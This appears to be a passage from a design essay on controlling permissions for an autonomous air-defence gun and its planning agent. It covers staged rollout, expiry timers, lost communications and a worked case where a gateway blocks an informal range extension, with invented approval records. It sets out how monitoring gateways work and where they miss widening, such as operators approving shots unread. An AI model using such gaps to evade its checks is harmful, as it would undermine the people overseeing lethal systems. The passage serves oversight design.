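Staged release limits the damage from faults that the tests miss. At each stage, the force has to confirm that the change took effect. A delivery receipt is weak evidence, since a battery can store a new file and keep running the old one. The battery should report the version it is running, and the crew should then test the new limit with simulated targets just inside and just outside it. If the new limit is 5 km, for example, the controller should accept a simulated drone at 4.9 km and reject one at 5.1 km. The shift leader should confirm separately that the crew knows the new rule.

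The log should record each request to change an agent's permissions, the test results, who made the decision, and what happened afterwards. It should include refused requests and added permissions that were never used, since the latter are good candidates for withdrawal. Logs usually fail because they are too long for anyone to read, so each entry needs a review date and a person responsible for reviewing it.

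### Expiry and lost communications

When a widened permission has an expiry date, somebody has to decide whether it is still necessary. But the permission may expire at a bad moment, or people may renew it out of habit. The owner should therefore receive a warning a few days before the expiry date, and whoever renews the permission should cite results from the period that is ending.

Expiry is harder to handle when the crew loses contact with the gun. Nobody is then supervising automatic fire, so the gun should stop it at once. Similarly, Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon that cannot complete an attack within its limits of time and area to end the attack or get further input from an operator.

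If the base loses contact with headquarters, the crew can still supervise the gun, and the last version of the permissions that the battery confirmed should stay in force. Tightening every permission would let an enemy weaken the base by jamming the link, while widening them would let the enemy provoke automatic fire. Each widening already in force should expire on a timer inside the battery, for example after 24 hours without contact.

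*Provable Authority* describes checking a permission at every use, which would be stricter than the timer but cannot work over a jammed link. With the timer, if headquarters withdraws a permission but cannot reach the battery, the battery could go on using it for up to 24 hours. A shorter timer reduces that danger but makes the base more likely to lose a permission it needs.

A widening should not lapse in the middle of an attack. The battery could delay the expiry until no drone has been near for 15 minutes, up to a fixed limit of, say, two hours. Its timer should measure elapsed time on an internal clock, because an enemy may be able to fake satellite time signals. Tightenings, other than the crew's emergency stop, should not expire on a timer. Headquarters may have shortened the zone because of a new civilian air route, and aircraft will still be using that route when the link fails.

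While an update spreads, one battery may have a 5 km zone and its neighbour a 3 km zone. Other units should assume the wider zone when avoiding danger and the narrower one when relying on protection. Helicopter pilots, for example, should stay more than 5 km from any battery that might have either version, while the base should count on cover only out to 3 km. This reduces flexibility somewhat while the versions differ. When an update narrows the zone, everybody nearby should likewise assume that the old, wider zone is still active until the battery confirms the change.

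Headquarters and the base might each change a permission while they are out of contact. If headquarters has shortened the zone to 2 km and the base has extended it to 4 km, the battery should use 2 km when the link returns, until the two owners agree. In general, it should allow only what both versions allow, but never less than the floor.

### An informal request and its refusal

Suppose that one night, before anyone has approved A or C, a drone destroys a parked helicopter. The base commander tells the shift leader that nothing is to get through again. He says the crew should push the zone out from 3 km to 5 km and let the gun handle it, and that headquarters is fine with this. The shift leader types the commander's words into the planning agent, which tries to make both changes.

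| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:10 | The gateway blocks 5 km, because the base's approved range ends at 4 km. It also blocks automatic fire, which only headquarters may approve. It logs the commander's words and tells the agent to stop. |
| 02:11 | The agent tells the crew that nothing has changed. It drafts two requests and sends them to the duty officer at headquarters. |
| 02:14 | The base commander and his air defence officer sign an extension to 4 km for eight hours. |
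| 02:25 | The duty officer finds no decision behind the claim that headquarters agreed. He refuses both changes for now and opens requests A and C. |
| 06:00 | If nobody has decided by now, the requests move to the deputy commander. Silence does not count as approval. |

The commander gets part of what he wants within four minutes, because 4 km is inside his range. He also learns who can decide the rest. A refusal without that information would give the crew a reason to look for a way around the gateway.

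The gateway can do this because the remark led to a specific action. If the commander had said only that nothing was to get through, and the operator had begun approving every shot without looking, the gateway would have detected nothing unusual. Finding that kind of widening still requires checking the gun's records.

### The records for A and C

Headquarters then tests both proposals and approves each with conditions. All the figures are invented.

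| Field | A: zone to 5 km | C: automatic fire |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Base commander | Base commander |
| Reason | A drone at 40 metres per second takes 125 seconds to cover 5 km, but only 75 to cover 3 km | The crew cannot approve shots fast enough when more than ten drones attack |
| Present entry | 3 km; approved range to 4 km; ceiling 5 km | An operator approves each shot |
| Type of change | Widening outside the approved range | Widening that adds an operating state; the lawyers record why the base-defence exemption applies |
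| Approvers | Operations director at headquarters; head of the test unit | Combatant commander; head of the test unit |
| Also consulted | Host country's air traffic control, helicopter unit, neighbouring batteries | The same |
| Main test | Day: 2 of 3,000 harmless objects mislabelled. Night: 1 of 300 | No wrong shot in 3,000 encounters by day and 3,000 by night, all within 3 km |
| Behaviour that should not change | Labels within 3 km, stop switch, hourly cap | Manual mode, stop switch, hourly cap, return to manual after a power cut |
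| Decision | 5 km by day only; an operator approves each shot | Only within 3 km, only if radar and camera both identify a drone, and only after two sensors each count more than ten drones in ten minutes |
| First stage | One battery for a week | One battery for its first three raids |
| Stop condition | Nine mislabelled harmless objects in a week, or one aircraft with people on board | One wrong shot, or one mislabelled aircraft with people on board |
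| Receipt | Controller accepts a simulated drone at 4.9 km and rejects one at 5.1 km | Gun stays in manual for ten simulated drones, switches for eleven, and stops on command |
| Expiry | 30 days | 14 days; each use ends 15 minutes after the last drone leaves |
| Without headquarters | 24 hours, then 3 km | 24 hours or two uses, then manual |
| Rollback | 3 km | Manual |
| Review | Day 25, by the operations director | After each use, by an officer outside the base |

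Headquarters set a limit of 0.5% for A's upper bound, because an operator would still check each shot. The daylight result gives a bound of about 0.2%, which passes. The night result gives about 1.6%, so the base keeps its old limit after dark. The classifier may be as good at night, but 300 trials are too few to show it.

A's stop condition had to be recalculated because the earlier limit of six mislabelled objects a week assumed that about 2,000 harmless objects crossed a 3 km zone. About 3,800 would cross a zone of 5 km by day and 3 km by night, if they are spread evenly. At the old error rate of 1 in 1,000, a limit of six would wrongly stop a release in almost one week in five. A limit of nine would do so in about one week in 60, as the earlier limit did for 2,000 objects.

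C had to meet a stricter standard. At that error rate, the classifier alone would almost certainly have failed a test that allowed no wrong shots, so the decision also requires the radar to agree. About 12 harmless objects cross the 3 km zone each hour. If a raid keeps automatic fire on for an hour, a bound of 1 wrong shot per 1,000 harmless objects means at most about 0.012 wrong shots, or fewer than one per 80 such raids. If the crew left automatic fire on all week, the same bound would mean at most about two wrong shots.

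The two approvals also interact. If a large raid arrives by day while the zone is 5 km, the controller must shorten the zone to 3 km before it switches to automatic fire, because nobody tested automatic fire beyond that distance. After the raid, it must restore operator approval before it extends the zone back to 5 km. Otherwise, the gun would briefly have permission to fire automatically out to 5 km.
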